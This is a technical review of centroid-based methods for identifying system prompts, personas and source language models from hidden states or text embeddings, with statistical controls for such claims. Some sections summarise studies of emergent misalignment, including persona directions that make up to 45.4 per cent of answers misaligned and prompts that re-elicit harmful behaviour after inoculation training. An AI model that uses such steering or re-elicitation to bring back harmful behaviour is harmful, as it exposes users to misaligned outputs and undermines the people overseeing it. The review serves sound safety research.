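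*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) used stricter controls for learned prefixes, which have no words to match. It compared each prefix with random vectors of the same length and with its own vectors in shuffled order. The learned prefixes changed the model's preference between two answers much more than the random vectors did. The shuffled prefixes kept much of this effect in Qwen3-8B but lost most of it in Gemma.

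Whether wording counts as an artefact depends on the claim. Differences in wording and length are legitimate evidence if the task is to tell which of 30 known prompts is in use. But a centroid that is claimed to identify a character should also match representations produced by a differently worded prompt for that character. *The Assistant Axis* has five prompts per role, so one could test this by building each centroid from four of them and holding out the fifth.

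### The same text after two prompts

Having the model read the same reply after different system prompts removes the effect of the reply's wording. Nadaf (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model wrote a reply under a neutral prompt, then read it after a prompt that described the writer as reckless and harmful, and again after one that described the writer as cautious and helpful. Nadaf checked that the reply tokens were identical and averaged the difference between the two sets of states over those tokens.

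In the additive model, let r be the shared user prompt and reply. The difference between prompts A and B is

h(A, r) − h(B, r) = a_A − a_B + i_Ar − i_Br

Both m and b_r cancel exactly. What remains is the average effect of the prompts and their interaction with this text.

Nadaf repeated the comparison for three kinds of contrast. Persona prompts varied the writer's character, style prompts varied features such as formality, and topic prompts varied the subject. Each kind had 12 pairs of prompts in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. An earlier version used a single pair of formal and casual prompts for style in every domain, which made style look more consistent across domains than it was.

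For each contrast and domain, Nadaf found the four directions that best captured the differences over 24 layers. The overlap between two sets is an average squared cosine, which is 1 if they span the same subspace and 0 if they are perpendicular. The middle column of the table compares the same contrast across domains. For the last column, Nadaf combined the four domains into eight shared directions per contrast.

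| Contrast | Average overlap between domains | Overlap with the shared persona directions |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | – |
| Style | 0.801 | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 0.097 |
| Random directions | 0.0008 | 0.0016 |

The overlap is about 1,000 times the value for random directions for style, 657 times for persona, and nearly 600 times for topic. Because all three are so high, the persona overlap alone is weak evidence about personas in particular. Changing the system prompt evidently shifts states along a limited set of directions, whatever the prompt is about. Style has the highest overlap because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine and in code.

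The last column is better evidence that the persona directions are distinct. About 82 per cent of the shared persona subspace lies outside the style subspace, and about 90 per cent lies outside the topic subspace. Nadaf had decided in advance to count an overlap below 0.30 as distinct. Nadaf acknowledges that other style prompts might have given a different overlap.

The reply was identical across prompts, so differences in the reply can't explain the result, but differences between the prompts still could. The persona pairs had matched lengths and shared a sentence frame, but Nadaf doesn't claim that they matched in every respect. Using 12 descriptions makes it less likely that a single word such as "reckless" explains the result. The study also measured overlap between subspaces, not how often centroids can be used to identify the right prompt on new text. Because the reply was generated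 from a neutral prompt, the states show how the model processes a text after a persona prompt, which may differ from how it generates text in that persona.

### Similarity to an inoculation prompt

Distance to a prefix centroid can also help predict behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting reduces this effect by putting a prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and leaving it out after training. But other system prompts can bring the harmful behaviour back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied which prompts do so in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*.

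They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five harmful datasets, then tested 18 system prompts. With no system prompt, the smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 48.1 per cent under the original inoculation prompt. In a second experiment, they trained models to answer in capital letters after the prompt "You always capitalize your responses", then tested 20 prompts.

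Kwon and colleagues averaged the states at the last prompt token over all the training examples. Every example followed the inoculation prompt, so this average is a prefix centroid. For each test prompt, they computed the cosine similarity between this centroid and the state after each of a set of questions, then averaged the similarities. They measured behaviour on different questions, so shared questions could not explain the correlation.

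The table shows the rank correlation between each similarity measure and how often a prompt brought the behaviour back. Text similarity is the cosine between the two prompts' vectors from a separate text encoder.

| Behaviour | Model | Cosine with the training centroid | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
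| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The text baseline shows that the centroid captures something that a general measure of similar wording or meaning misses. The baseline fails for capital letters, probably because a prompt such as "Do not write in uppercase" resembles the inoculation prompt but asks for the opposite. A request to speak as a town crier resembles it much less, yet could plausibly lead to capitals. The comparison slightly favours the hidden states because Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation in a sweep on held-out prompts, while the text measure had no layer to tune.

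The training centroid also contains the topic of the training data. A prompt that tells the model to be a doctor may move its states towards a centroid of medical questions even if it doesn't bring back harmful behaviour. A second measure avoids this by comparing the state after each test prompt with the state after the inoculation prompt on the same question, so the question term is the same in both. The results were similar, so topic probably doesn't explain the correlation. This measure is always 1 for the inoculation prompt itself, because the two states are identical, so that prompt provides less evidence than the other 17 or 19.

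Kwon and colleagues describe the results as correlational. A prompt might change the states and the behaviour through separate mechanisms, in which case moving the states closer to the centroid would not restore the behaviour.

### Centroid cosine on unprefixed states

LeVi, David and Fomin found that centroid cosine was nearly useless for a different task, predicting which extra dataset would most improve a detector of prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model). They report this in *An Introspective Lens for Mining Reasoning Features in Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, and give the details in a longer paper, *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026).

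The researchers used 18 datasets and repeated the test 50 times with different random choices. Each test used ten datasets as the initial training set, one as the target, and six as candidates for addition. They ranked the candidates by how similar their states were to the target's. When the model read the prompts without a prefix, the rank correlation between centroid cosine and the outcome was only 0.03.

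This result shows that a high cosine between two centroids is weak evidence for any relationship beyond the similarity itself. It doesn't show that centroids fail to identify prefixes, because the states had no prefix and the centroids belonged to datasets. It also doesn't show that centroids fail to identify datasets, because the rule might name the source of every prompt correctly even if cosine is a poor guide to which dataset helps most. For example, the candidate most similar to the target may add nothing that the first ten datasets lack.

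The predictions improved when LeVi and colleagues put a fixed instruction before every prompt, asking whether the prompt was malicious. They subtracted the unprefixed state from the prefixed one and compared datasets by the centroids of these differences. The correlation rose to 0.37. The best combination of three measures was defined for only 19 of the 50 trials. It picked the most helpful dataset in 18 of them, but the researchers had chosen the combination using those same trials. Across all 50 trials, the best pair of measures was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

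The differences between prefixed and unprefixed states are more relevant to prefix centroids, because they indicate how large the interaction is. Without interaction, a prefix would shift every state by the same vector, and adding the average shift to an unprefixed state would predict the prefixed state exactly. LeVi and colleagues measured this prediction's error relative to the size of the shift, so 0 means a perfect prediction and 1 means no better than ignoring the prefix. The error ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 across four prefixes and two models.

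The average shift had a cosine of 0.80 with the individual shifts in the best case, where a short story about a man named Bob who rode a desert animal came before the names of 80 objects in the input to Gemma-2-9B. In the worst case, the instruction about malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was 0.31. Squaring these values suggests that the average shift accounted for about 64 and 10 per cent of the squared length of a typical shift.

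Large interactions between prefix and input are unsurprising here, because each prefix asks a yes-or-no question and the state just before the answer has to reflect that answer, which varies between inputs. A prompt that only sets a tone may interact less. In a crossed design, interactions don't bias the centroids, but they add to the within-class spread on new inputs, and averaging more examples into the centroids doesn't remove them from the query.

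### Identifying a prefix and using the same information

To test whether the model uses the difference that a centroid detects, a researcher has to change the states and observe the effect.

Rana's experiments show that a state can contain information well before the model uses it. Each centroid was the average state for questions that received the same answer, such as "Argentina". In four models, the answer suddenly became much easier to read from the states at one layer, between 47 and 71 per cent of the way through the network. In the layer before that jump, the nearest centroid already matched the model's answer for 28 to 35 per cent of test questions, compared with 6 to 8 per cent when Rana shuffled the answers.

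For questions the model had answered wrongly, Rana then took the right answer's centroid minus the given answer's centroid and added the result to the model's state. Before the jump, this corrected at most 1 per cent of the answers. Near the end of the network it corrected 83 to 97 per cent, while random moves of the same length gave the right answer in 2 to 4 per cent of cases. The smaller size of the early moves doesn't explain their failure, because in the smallest model, enlarging them to 44 per cent of the state's length still corrected no more than 4 per cent of the answers. Rana suggests that later layers may overwrite the early change but did not test this.

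The same test works for prefixes. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* copies states from a run without the prefix into a run with it, at the tokens of the question. Let M be the model's preference for the answer that the prefix favours. The share of the prefix's effect that disappears is

R = (M_prefixed − M_patched) / (M_prefixed − M_unprefixed)

If M is 3 with the prefix, −1 without it, and 0 after the copying, then R = 0.75, so the copied states accounted for three quarters of the effect. To test a centroid specifically, a researcher could replace only the part of the state that lies along the difference between two prefix centroids.

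Nadaf tested the persona directions by removing and adding them. After fine-tuning on harmful data, 27.7 per cent of the model's answers were broadly misaligned. Removing the persona directions throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. The directions therefore affect behaviour, but they affect more than misalignment, because removing them also eliminated the narrow habit that the training was meant to teach. Removing them after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

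LeVi and colleagues found that a prefix's average effect may have little influence on the answer. When they asked whether neutral objects such as a piano belonged in a desert, adding the difference between the centroids for "yes" and "no" changed 11 or 12 of 12 answers to "yes". Adding the average shift caused by the prefix changed at most two. The test question already asked about deserts, so adding the average effect of asking may have been largely redundant.

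In other cases, the average shift does affect the answer. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave a model system prompts such as "My favorite color is emerald" and had it produce lists of numbers. A copy of the model trained on those lists often came to prefer emerald or a related colour. For each system prompt, they averaged the difference between the model's states with and without the prompt over the same requests. Adding 30 per cent of this vector to an untrained copy changed its stated preferences. Across 12 experiments with colours, cities, animals and trees, these changes correlated with what the trained copies had learned, with coefficients from 0.35 to 0.81.

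Distances between prefix centroids can track behaviour for one prefix but not for others. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write summaries in 22 personas, then asked it in each persona, and as the ordinary Assistant, whether it had written them. The farther a persona's centroid was from the Assistant's, the less often the Assistant claimed that persona's text (correlation −0.88). When the other personas judged, the correlation averaged −0.26 and was positive for a few. Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't alone explain why the pirate claimed 97 per cent of the dragon's summaries while the dragon claimed 30 per cent of the pirate's.

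## Which language model wrote a text

Researchers who want to know which language model wrote a text often have only the text. They can use one text encoder to turn every candidate model's answers into vectors in a shared space, then average each model's vectors to get its centroid. An answer depends on the question and any persona the model was told to adopt, as well as on the model, and a strong influence can hide a weaker one.

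### Nine models and five personas

Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, asked nine models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, for ranked lists of up to 25 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as a metaphor about time or a tip for managing a team. Each model answered under five personas drawn from invented identity profiles of 10,000 to 30,000 characters. This gave 4,500 combinations of model, persona and request, or cells, with up to 15 lists in each.

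Another language model extracted one concept from each list entry, and a clustering algorithm grouped concepts with similar embeddings. A concept's salience in a cell is

S = (1/N) Σ (L − R + 1)/L

where N is the number of lists, L is a list's length and R is the concept's rank in it. The sum covers only the lists that contain the concept. A concept that comes first in one list of four, third in another and is missing from a third list has a salience of (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

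A nearest-centroid classifier identified the model for 87.7 per cent of cells. It identified the persona for 10.1 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among the five personas.

The paper doesn't specify the similarity measure behind this classifier. It mentions cosine only in a separate check for concepts that repeat the question's wording, so the results apply to nearest-centroid identification in general, not cosine in particular. Each question also has its own clusters, so salience scores for different questions share no coordinates. Since one test compares answers across questions, the classifier probably used the average embedding of each cell's concepts instead.

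### Why persona accuracy was below chance

According to an appendix, the classifier picks the cell most similar to the one left out. If so, it works like a nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1, except that each neighbour is an average of many concepts. Four of the remaining cells contain the same model's answers to the same question under the other personas. These are likely to be the most similar, and whenever the classifier picks one of them, it identifies the model correctly but not the persona.

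Wigler and Tsfasman don't state that these four cells stayed in the comparison, but their figures fit this reading closely. If the persona can be right only when the model is wrong, persona accuracy can't exceed the model's error rate. The table gives percentages.

| Answers | Model right | Model wrong | Persona right | One fifth of "model wrong" | Persona right with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
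| All nine models | 87.7 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| A separate set of 27 questions | 83.6 | 16.4 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.4 | 30.6 | 23.6 | 6.1 | – |

In every row, persona accuracy is between two thirds and five sixths of the model's error rate. The results with shuffled labels fit too. If the shuffle only swaps the five persona labels among the cells for one model and question, the four closest other cells still never have the right label. A cell from another model has it one time in five, so the expected accuracy is a fifth of the model's error rate, or 2.5 and 3.3 per cent. The study reports 2.4 and 3.3 per cent.

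The right baseline for 10.1 per cent is therefore 2.4 per cent, not 20, and the persona does affect the answers. When the closest cell came from another model, it had the right persona about 82 per cent of the time (10.1/12.3). This doesn't mean personas are easy to identify in general, because another model's cell is most likely to be the closest when the persona has an unusually strong effect.

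On the same reading, the 87.7 per cent mainly measures whether a model's answers stay similar when its persona changes, because the classifier could compare each cell with the same model's answers to the same question. It doesn't show that the model could be identified from its answer to a new question. Wigler and Tsfasman found further evidence that the models differ in a separate test. On each of the 97 questions they could analyse, the models favoured different concepts to a degree that chance would rarely produce.

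### A small example of below-chance bias

The bias can also affect centroids averaged over several models. Suppose two models each answer one question as persona A and as persona B, and the persona has no effect. The first model's answer always has the vector (1, 0), and the second model's always has the vector (0, 1).

When the first model's answer as persona A is left out, A's centroid is the second model's answer, (0, 1), and B's centroid is the average of both models' answers, (0.5, 0.5). The left-out vector, (1, 0), has a cosine of 0 with A's centroid and 0.71 with B's, so the rule wrongly picks B. The same happens with the other three answers, so persona accuracy is 0 per cent. Classifying by model centroid, however, gives the correct model every time.

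The error happens because removing the test item takes the first model out of A's centroid but not out of B's. Removing all four answers to the question would treat both personas alike, and accuracy on a new question would then be at chance. With 100 questions, each persona centroid would average about 900 cells, so one missing cell would usually matter much less. The large shortfall in CHOIR also suggests that the classifier compared single cells.

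Neuroscientists have met the same problem. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with two conditions, A and B, and four scanning runs. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. The measurement is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial, whatever the condition. Both conditions average 15 over the four runs, so the order effect cancels.

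The effect of order no longer cancels out when the researcher leaves out one run for testing. If A came first in that run, A's values in the other three runs are 10, 20 and 20, with a mean of 16.7, and B's are 20, 10 and 10, with a mean of 13.3. A's test value is 10, which is closer to B's mean, and B's test value is 20, which is closer to A's mean. Both predictions are wrong in this run and, by symmetry, in the other three.

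Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the design variables. For CHOIR, one could replace each cell with a vector that records only the model and the question, then run the persona classifier on these vectors. Any accuracy other than 20 per cent would indicate a bias, without anyone having to look at the answers.

Leaving out single items can push scores below chance even without a second factor. Suppose a dataset has 50 positive and 50 negative cases. Leaving out a positive case leaves 49 positives among 99, and leaving out a negative case leaves 50. A classifier that has learned only the frequency of positives then gives each positive case a score of 0.495 and each negative case 0.505, so every negative case ranks above every positive one. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe’er and Korem, 2025) reports that logistic regression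 on random data had an average AUC of 0.23 instead of 0.5. The paper's correction also removes a random training case with the opposite label, so that the proportions stay the same each time.

### Pooled and within-model comparisons

A strong factor can hide a weaker one even when the test items are entirely new. Suppose personas A and B add (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to an answer, while the two models add (3, 5) and (−3, −5). The four possible answers are then:

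| | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | (4, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Second model | (−2, −5) | (−4, −5) |

Averaging over the models cancels their contributions and gives the exact persona centroids, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). But each query still contains its own model's contribution. The first coordinate is positive for both of the first model's answers, so the rule assigns both to A. It assigns both of the second model's answers to B. Accuracy is 50 per cent, which is chance, even though the persona changes every answer.

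If the model is known, comparing the answer only with that model's persona centroids solves the problem. In the example, the answer (2, 5) has a cosine of 0.96 with the first model's centroid for A and 1 with its centroid for B, so the rule correctly picks B. Subtracting each model's average from its answers would also work, since the pooled centroids would then classify all four answers correctly.

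Wigler and Tsfasman ran this within-model comparison, leaving out one question at a time and building each model's five persona centroids from the other 99. No centroid included an answer to the test question, so chance accuracy was 20 per cent. Overall accuracy was 32.3 per cent (95 per cent interval 30.9 to 33.7), and accuracy by model ranged from 26.0 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 39.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4.1's persona accuracy of 1 per cent in the pooled test had therefore greatly understated the persona's effect.

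Some of the remaining signal may come from the long profiles themselves, since a profile that mentions fairness may lead a model to list fairness more often. Across the nine models, persona accuracy tended to be higher where answers were closer to the profile text (rank correlation 0.80). The researchers therefore removed the concepts closest to that text and recomputed the centroids. In the strictest version, which kept 63.4 per cent of the concepts, accuracy fell to 28.4 per cent, a loss of about a third of the accuracy above chance. Having fewer concepts could also lower accuracy, and removing the same number at random would show by how much.

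The within-model result also does not show whether a persona changes different models in the same way. Each model has its own centroids, so the rule can use a shift that occurs in only one of them. A stricter test would subtract each model's average, build the persona centroids from eight models and classify the answers of the ninth.

### Subtracting the average answer to each prompt

The prompt can obscure which model wrote an answer, just as the model can obscure the persona. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different family, such as Llama, Qwen or Claude. They used an OpenAI text encoder to turn each answer into a vector of 1,536 numbers, then centred the vectors for each prompt separately to remove the prompt's influence.

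As with system prompts, subtracting the average of all eight answers to a prompt removes everything they have in common. This leaves the model's average contribution and its interaction with the prompt. Subtracting one overall mean instead would leave the prompt's contribution in every query.

The researchers then trained a logistic regression, instead of using centroids, to predict which model wrote each answer. They put all answers to a prompt in either the training set or the test set, so the test prompts were new. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where chance is 12.5. To remove surface cues, they cut words from both ends of each answer, then stripped its formatting, capital letters and punctuation. The last column uses counts of words and short character sequences instead of the encoder's vectors.

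| Version of the answers | Encoder vectors | Centred for each prompt | Word and character counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.04 | 83.75 | 80.07 |
| Surface cues removed | 50.94 | 69.35 | 67.76 |
| Fully paraphrased | 57.81 | 75.23 | 68.18 |
| Paraphrased, surface cues removed | 41.90 | 59.39 | 53.94 |

Centring raised accuracy by about 17 to 18 percentage points in all four versions. The vectors evidently contained more information about the model than the classifier could use before the prompt's contribution was removed. A small neural network improved similarly, from 68.10 to 84.46 per cent on the original answers. A centroid classifier might gain even more, because it can't give less weight to directions in which prompts differ, but the study didn't test this.

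Without centring, simple word counts did better than the text encoder's vectors in every version. Encoders trained to capture meaning may discard some of the wording habits that distinguish one model from another.

Per-prompt centring is often impossible in practice because it requires an answer from every candidate. Someone who finds an anonymous essay would have to know the prompt and be able to run all eight models on it. Modarres and colleagues therefore use the method only to measure how much information the vectors contain.

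Centring also makes the grouped split essential. The centred answers to one prompt add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the others. If seven of them were in the training set and the eighth in the test set, the seven would tend to push their own models' centroids away from the test answer, giving the right centroid an advantage. Accuracy would then be above chance even with random vectors. Splitting related items between the training and test sets can therefore inflate accuracy as well as lower it.

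### New prompts, other languages and close relatives

Modarres and colleagues tested the method on unfamiliar kinds of prompt by training on three prompt collections and testing on a fourth. Averaged over the four choices of held-out collection, accuracy with the centred vectors fell only from 83.75 to 80.75 per cent. Accuracy varied more with the type of task. On one held-out collection, it was 92.19 per cent for creative writing but 48.75 per cent for rewriting a given passage, where the models had much less freedom. With the uncentred vectors, accuracy on the same tasks was 68.75 and 30.31 per cent.

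Centring helped most when the language changed. A classifier trained on Persian answers and tested on English ones identified the model 16.81 per cent of the time with the original vectors, barely above chance, and 47.99 per cent of the time with centred vectors. All answers to a prompt were in the same language, so centring also removed whatever the encoder adds for that language. Subtracting one average per language might achieve part of this gain and would need only unlabelled answers in each language.

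The eight-way test is easier than many real cases because it includes only one model from each family. Using the encoder vectors to distinguish between Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters gave an accuracy of 55.38 per cent, where chance is 50. Centring raised this to 63.33 per cent. Some related models are easier to tell apart. For Mistral NeMo and a smaller model distilled from it (trained to imitate it), accuracy was 99.62 per cent even without centring.

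Accuracy also improves with longer texts. With 50 words of a paraphrased answer stripped of surface cues, it was between about 22 and 27 per cent, depending on which part of the answer the classifier received. With the full answer, it was about 50 per cent. All these tests assume that one of the candidates wrote the text. As in speaker recognition, a system that may be given input from an unknown source also needs a "none of these" option.

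### Comparing hidden states across models

One encoder can process text from different models, but each model's hidden states come from its own network. If the states have different lengths, such as 4,096 and 5,120 numbers, the cosine between them is undefined. If the lengths are equal, the cosine can be computed but is hard to interpret, because the coordinates may not mean the same thing in both models.

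Suppose one model represents a text by the vector (1, 0). A second model's vectors could be the first model's rotated by a quarter turn, with its later weights rotated to match, so that it represents the same text by (0, 1). Both models would make the same predictions, and the cosine between any two texts' vectors would be the same in both models. Yet the cosine between the two models' vectors for this text would be 0. Scaling every vector to a standard length wouldn't prevent this, because rotation doesn't change length.

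The coordinates of trained models are not completely arbitrary. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports an average alignment score of 0.27 between the coordinates of different models, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference appeared in all 12 model pairs but is far too small to make raw cosines useful.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, measured the effect on text encoders whose vectors all have 768 numbers. When two encoders were built on different underlying networks, their vectors for the same text had an average cosine between −0.03 and 0.04, and searching by cosine for the matching vector among 8,192 was no better than guessing. For three encoders built on BERT, the cosines were between 0.38 and 0.68 and the search almost always succeeded, probably because their common starting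 point had given them similar coordinates.

One solution is to learn a translation between the spaces. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space across different languages* (2025) does this with a rotation, and compares English, Chinese and French versions of BERT on sentences not used to fit the rotation. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found that a linear translation worked for the hidden states of larger language models after the final normalisation step, but not at any of the earlier layers tested.

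Jha and colleagues trained a translator without any matching pairs of texts. It raised the average cosine with the correct vector to between 0.74 and 0.92, but a high cosine didn't guarantee identification. On patient records, which were unlike the training data, translations from the Granite encoder to the GTE encoder had an average cosine of 0.85 with the correct vector, yet that vector was the closest only 8 per cent of the time. Patient records resemble one another, so the wrong vectors probably had high cosines too.

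### A shared space made of words

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) convert hidden states into words so that they don't have to learn a translation between models. They give each model 250 unfinished prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and take the hidden state at the last token. The model's output layer turns this state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens, written out as text, form a set that can be compared with any other model's set.

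The comparison uses Jaccard overlap, which is the number of strings in both sets divided by the number in either. If two models' sets are {Paris, the, a, located} and {Paris, the, one, known}, they share two of six strings, so the overlap is 0.33. This is closely related to cosine. If each set becomes a vector with a 1 for every string it contains and a 0 for every other string, the cosine here is 2/4 = 0.5. For two sets of equal size with cosine c, the overlap is

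J = c / (2 − c)

so both measures rank candidates in the same way on a single prompt. The rankings can differ after averaging over 250 prompts.

Some strings are common whatever the prompt, and models with the same tokenizer (the rule that splits text into tokens) share more of them. Wu and colleagues estimate this background overlap by comparing one model's set for a prompt with another model's set for a different prompt. Near the last layer, it averaged 0.089 for models with the same tokenizer and 0.054 for models with different tokenizers. The table shows the overlap before and after subtracting this background.

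| Relationship between the models | Overlap | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same lineage, different size | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Unrelated models also overlap substantially, so an overlap of 0.22 isn't evidence of common origin. The top row also shows that similarity doesn't prove that one model was derived from another. Models trained separately on the same data were at least as similar as a model and its fine-tuned version, although each of these two rows is based on only three pairs.

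The method works better in later layers. The AUC for telling models of the same lineage from others was 0.72 a quarter of the way through the network and 0.90 at the output. This is expected because training adapts the output layer to the final states, not the earlier ones. Differences between tokenizers still limit the method. If one model's tokenizer keeps a name as a single token and another's splits it in two, their sets may not match even when the answers are the same.

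Wu and colleagues also tried to find the origin of five DeepSeek models that had been fine-tuned from published ones. Among 33 candidates, the documented original ranked first in one case and second, behind a close relative, in the other four. When they removed the original from the list, a relative from the same developer came first in all five cases. The nearest match can therefore narrow down a model's family even when it is not the model's parent.

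## Controls for a claim of centroid identification

A high identification score can come from a real difference between sources, but it can also come from leaked test items or prompts of unequal length. The table lists the main controls in the order a researcher would run them, along with the alternative explanation each can rule out.

| Step | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| 1. Split the data by the unit that the claim says is new | The rule recognised a question, recording or prompt from the training data |
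| 2. Fit centroids, means, whitening and layer choice on training data only | Choices that suited the test items raised the score |
| 3. Repeat the whole analysis with labels shuffled within the design | The procedure gives such scores without any signal |
| 4. Compute the margin of error from independent units | A few lucky questions counted many times |
| 5. Predict the source from nuisance features alone | Length, position or wording gives the source away |
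| 6. Compare several rules on the same split | An offset, vector length or uneven variance produced the result |
| 7. Train on random labels that stay fixed for each item | The classifier memorised the items |

### Splitting by the unit of the claim

A grouped split keeps related items on the same side, and the claim determines which items count as related. If the claim is that centroids identify a system prompt even when the questions are new, all uses of a question should be on the same side. If the claim is that centroids identify a character however the prompt describes it, all uses of a prompt wording should be on the same side.

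A claim about both new questions and new wordings needs test states in which both are new. With five wordings per character and 240 questions, as in the study of 275 roles, a researcher could hold out one wording and 48 questions. Each character then has 4 × 192 = 768 states for training and 48 for testing. The other 384 are unused because each shares either its wording or its question with the test set.

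Ignoring the groups when splitting samples can produce a high score even when the labels reflect no real difference. White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, used recordings of electrical brain activity from 15 people watching emotional film clips. They cut about three minutes of each clip's recording into 185 one-second samples and split the samples at random between training and test sets. Classifiers told negative clips from neutral ones with 90.9 per cent accuracy. White and Power then swapped the labels of half the clips of each kind, which removed any real difference between the two labels, and the classifiers still reached 92.1 per cent. They had learned to recognise individual clips, which they could do because neighbouring seconds of a recording resemble each other whatever the viewer feels.

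Keeping each recording on one side of the split prevents this but can make the accuracy estimate too low. In a second experiment, where the true accuracy was known, White and Power found that random splits overestimated it by up to 25 per cent and that splits by recording underestimated it by up to 11 per cent. They recommend taking fewer samples from each recording and reporting both results.

Matched pairs reduce the problem in the data itself. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a marker of gender, race, religion or age, such as "man" and "woman". Each attribute had 340 pairs, each in its own context. All sentences with the same context, including both sentences of a pair, stayed on the same side of the split. Linear probes had an AUC of 1.000 for all four attributes in all six language models.

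Hai and Li also tried random splits in two of the models, which raised the AUC by at most 0.011. The increase was small because every context occurred with both labels, so recognising the context didn't help. Running both splits is an easy way to measure leakage in other datasets, where the increase may be much larger. But Hai and Li grouped by context and not by marker, so the same marker words could appear in training and testing. The perfect score therefore supports a claim about new contexts, but a claim about new ways of expressing gender would need a split by marker.

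Test items should also resemble the cases to which the claim will apply. When only 30 per cent of the sentences had a marker and the rest had random labels, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. Even a perfect marker detector could have reached only 0.755 (0.51 + 0.49/2), because neither sentence has a marker in 49 per cent (0.7²) of the pairs that the AUC compares, and those pairs can only be ranked at chance.

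### Fitting every choice on the training data

A researcher uses data to estimate the centroids, the mean to subtract and the whitening matrix, and to choose the layer. If any of that data includes the test items, the score is biased.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues use the terms "circular analysis" and "double dipping" for using the same data to select what to analyse and then to test it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), they demonstrated the problem with a centroid rule. People in an fMRI scanner judged whether pictured objects were animate in one task and whether they were pleasant in another. The researchers used all the data to select voxels that responded differently to at least two conditions. They split the data only after this selection, averaging the patterns for each condition separately in the odd and even scanning runs. They then assigned each even-run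 average to the odd-run average it correlated with more highly. This correlation is the cosine similarity between the two patterns after subtracting each pattern's mean across voxels.

The rule identified both the object's category and the task with more than 90 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50 per cent, but it was equally accurate on random numbers. Among thousands of voxels, some differ between conditions in the same way in both halves of the data by luck, and the researchers had selected those. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that finding was entirely an artefact. Accuracy for the category stayed at about 75 per cent, which suggests a real effect that the first analysis had exaggerated.

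Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 42 per cent of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They don't conclude that the main claims of all the affected papers were wrong, because the distortion may have been small or affected only a side result.

Selecting coordinates can bias a comparison of two sources even if the selection doesn't use the difference between them. Suppose source A has far more examples than source B, and a researcher keeps the coordinates where the sum of their averages is highest. B's average is noisier, so the selected coordinates tend to be ones where noise raised it, which tends to make the difference A − B too low there.

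Choosing a layer by its test score has a similar effect. Suppose none of a model's 32 layers contains any information about ten sources, and the researcher tests each layer on 200 independent items. The scores will average about 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If the layers were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 14.4 per cent on average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller, but reporting the best layer's test score still overstates the accuracy.

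Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used it to test whether a model's hidden state at the end of a programming task predicts whether the code it is about to write will pass the tests. Di Cicco split 444 tasks into training and test sets in 50 different ways. For each split, he chose the layer and the strength of the penalty against overfitting by cross-validation on the training tasks, and used the test tasks only for the final score. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 of the 50 splits and layer 29 in 13. The choice of layer probably mattered little, because all eight candidates had nearly the same validation AUC, from 0.873 to 0.878.

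A fixed three-way split of the data takes less computation. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, trained their main probes on one set of questions, chose among versions of each probe on a second, and computed the reported accuracy on a third.

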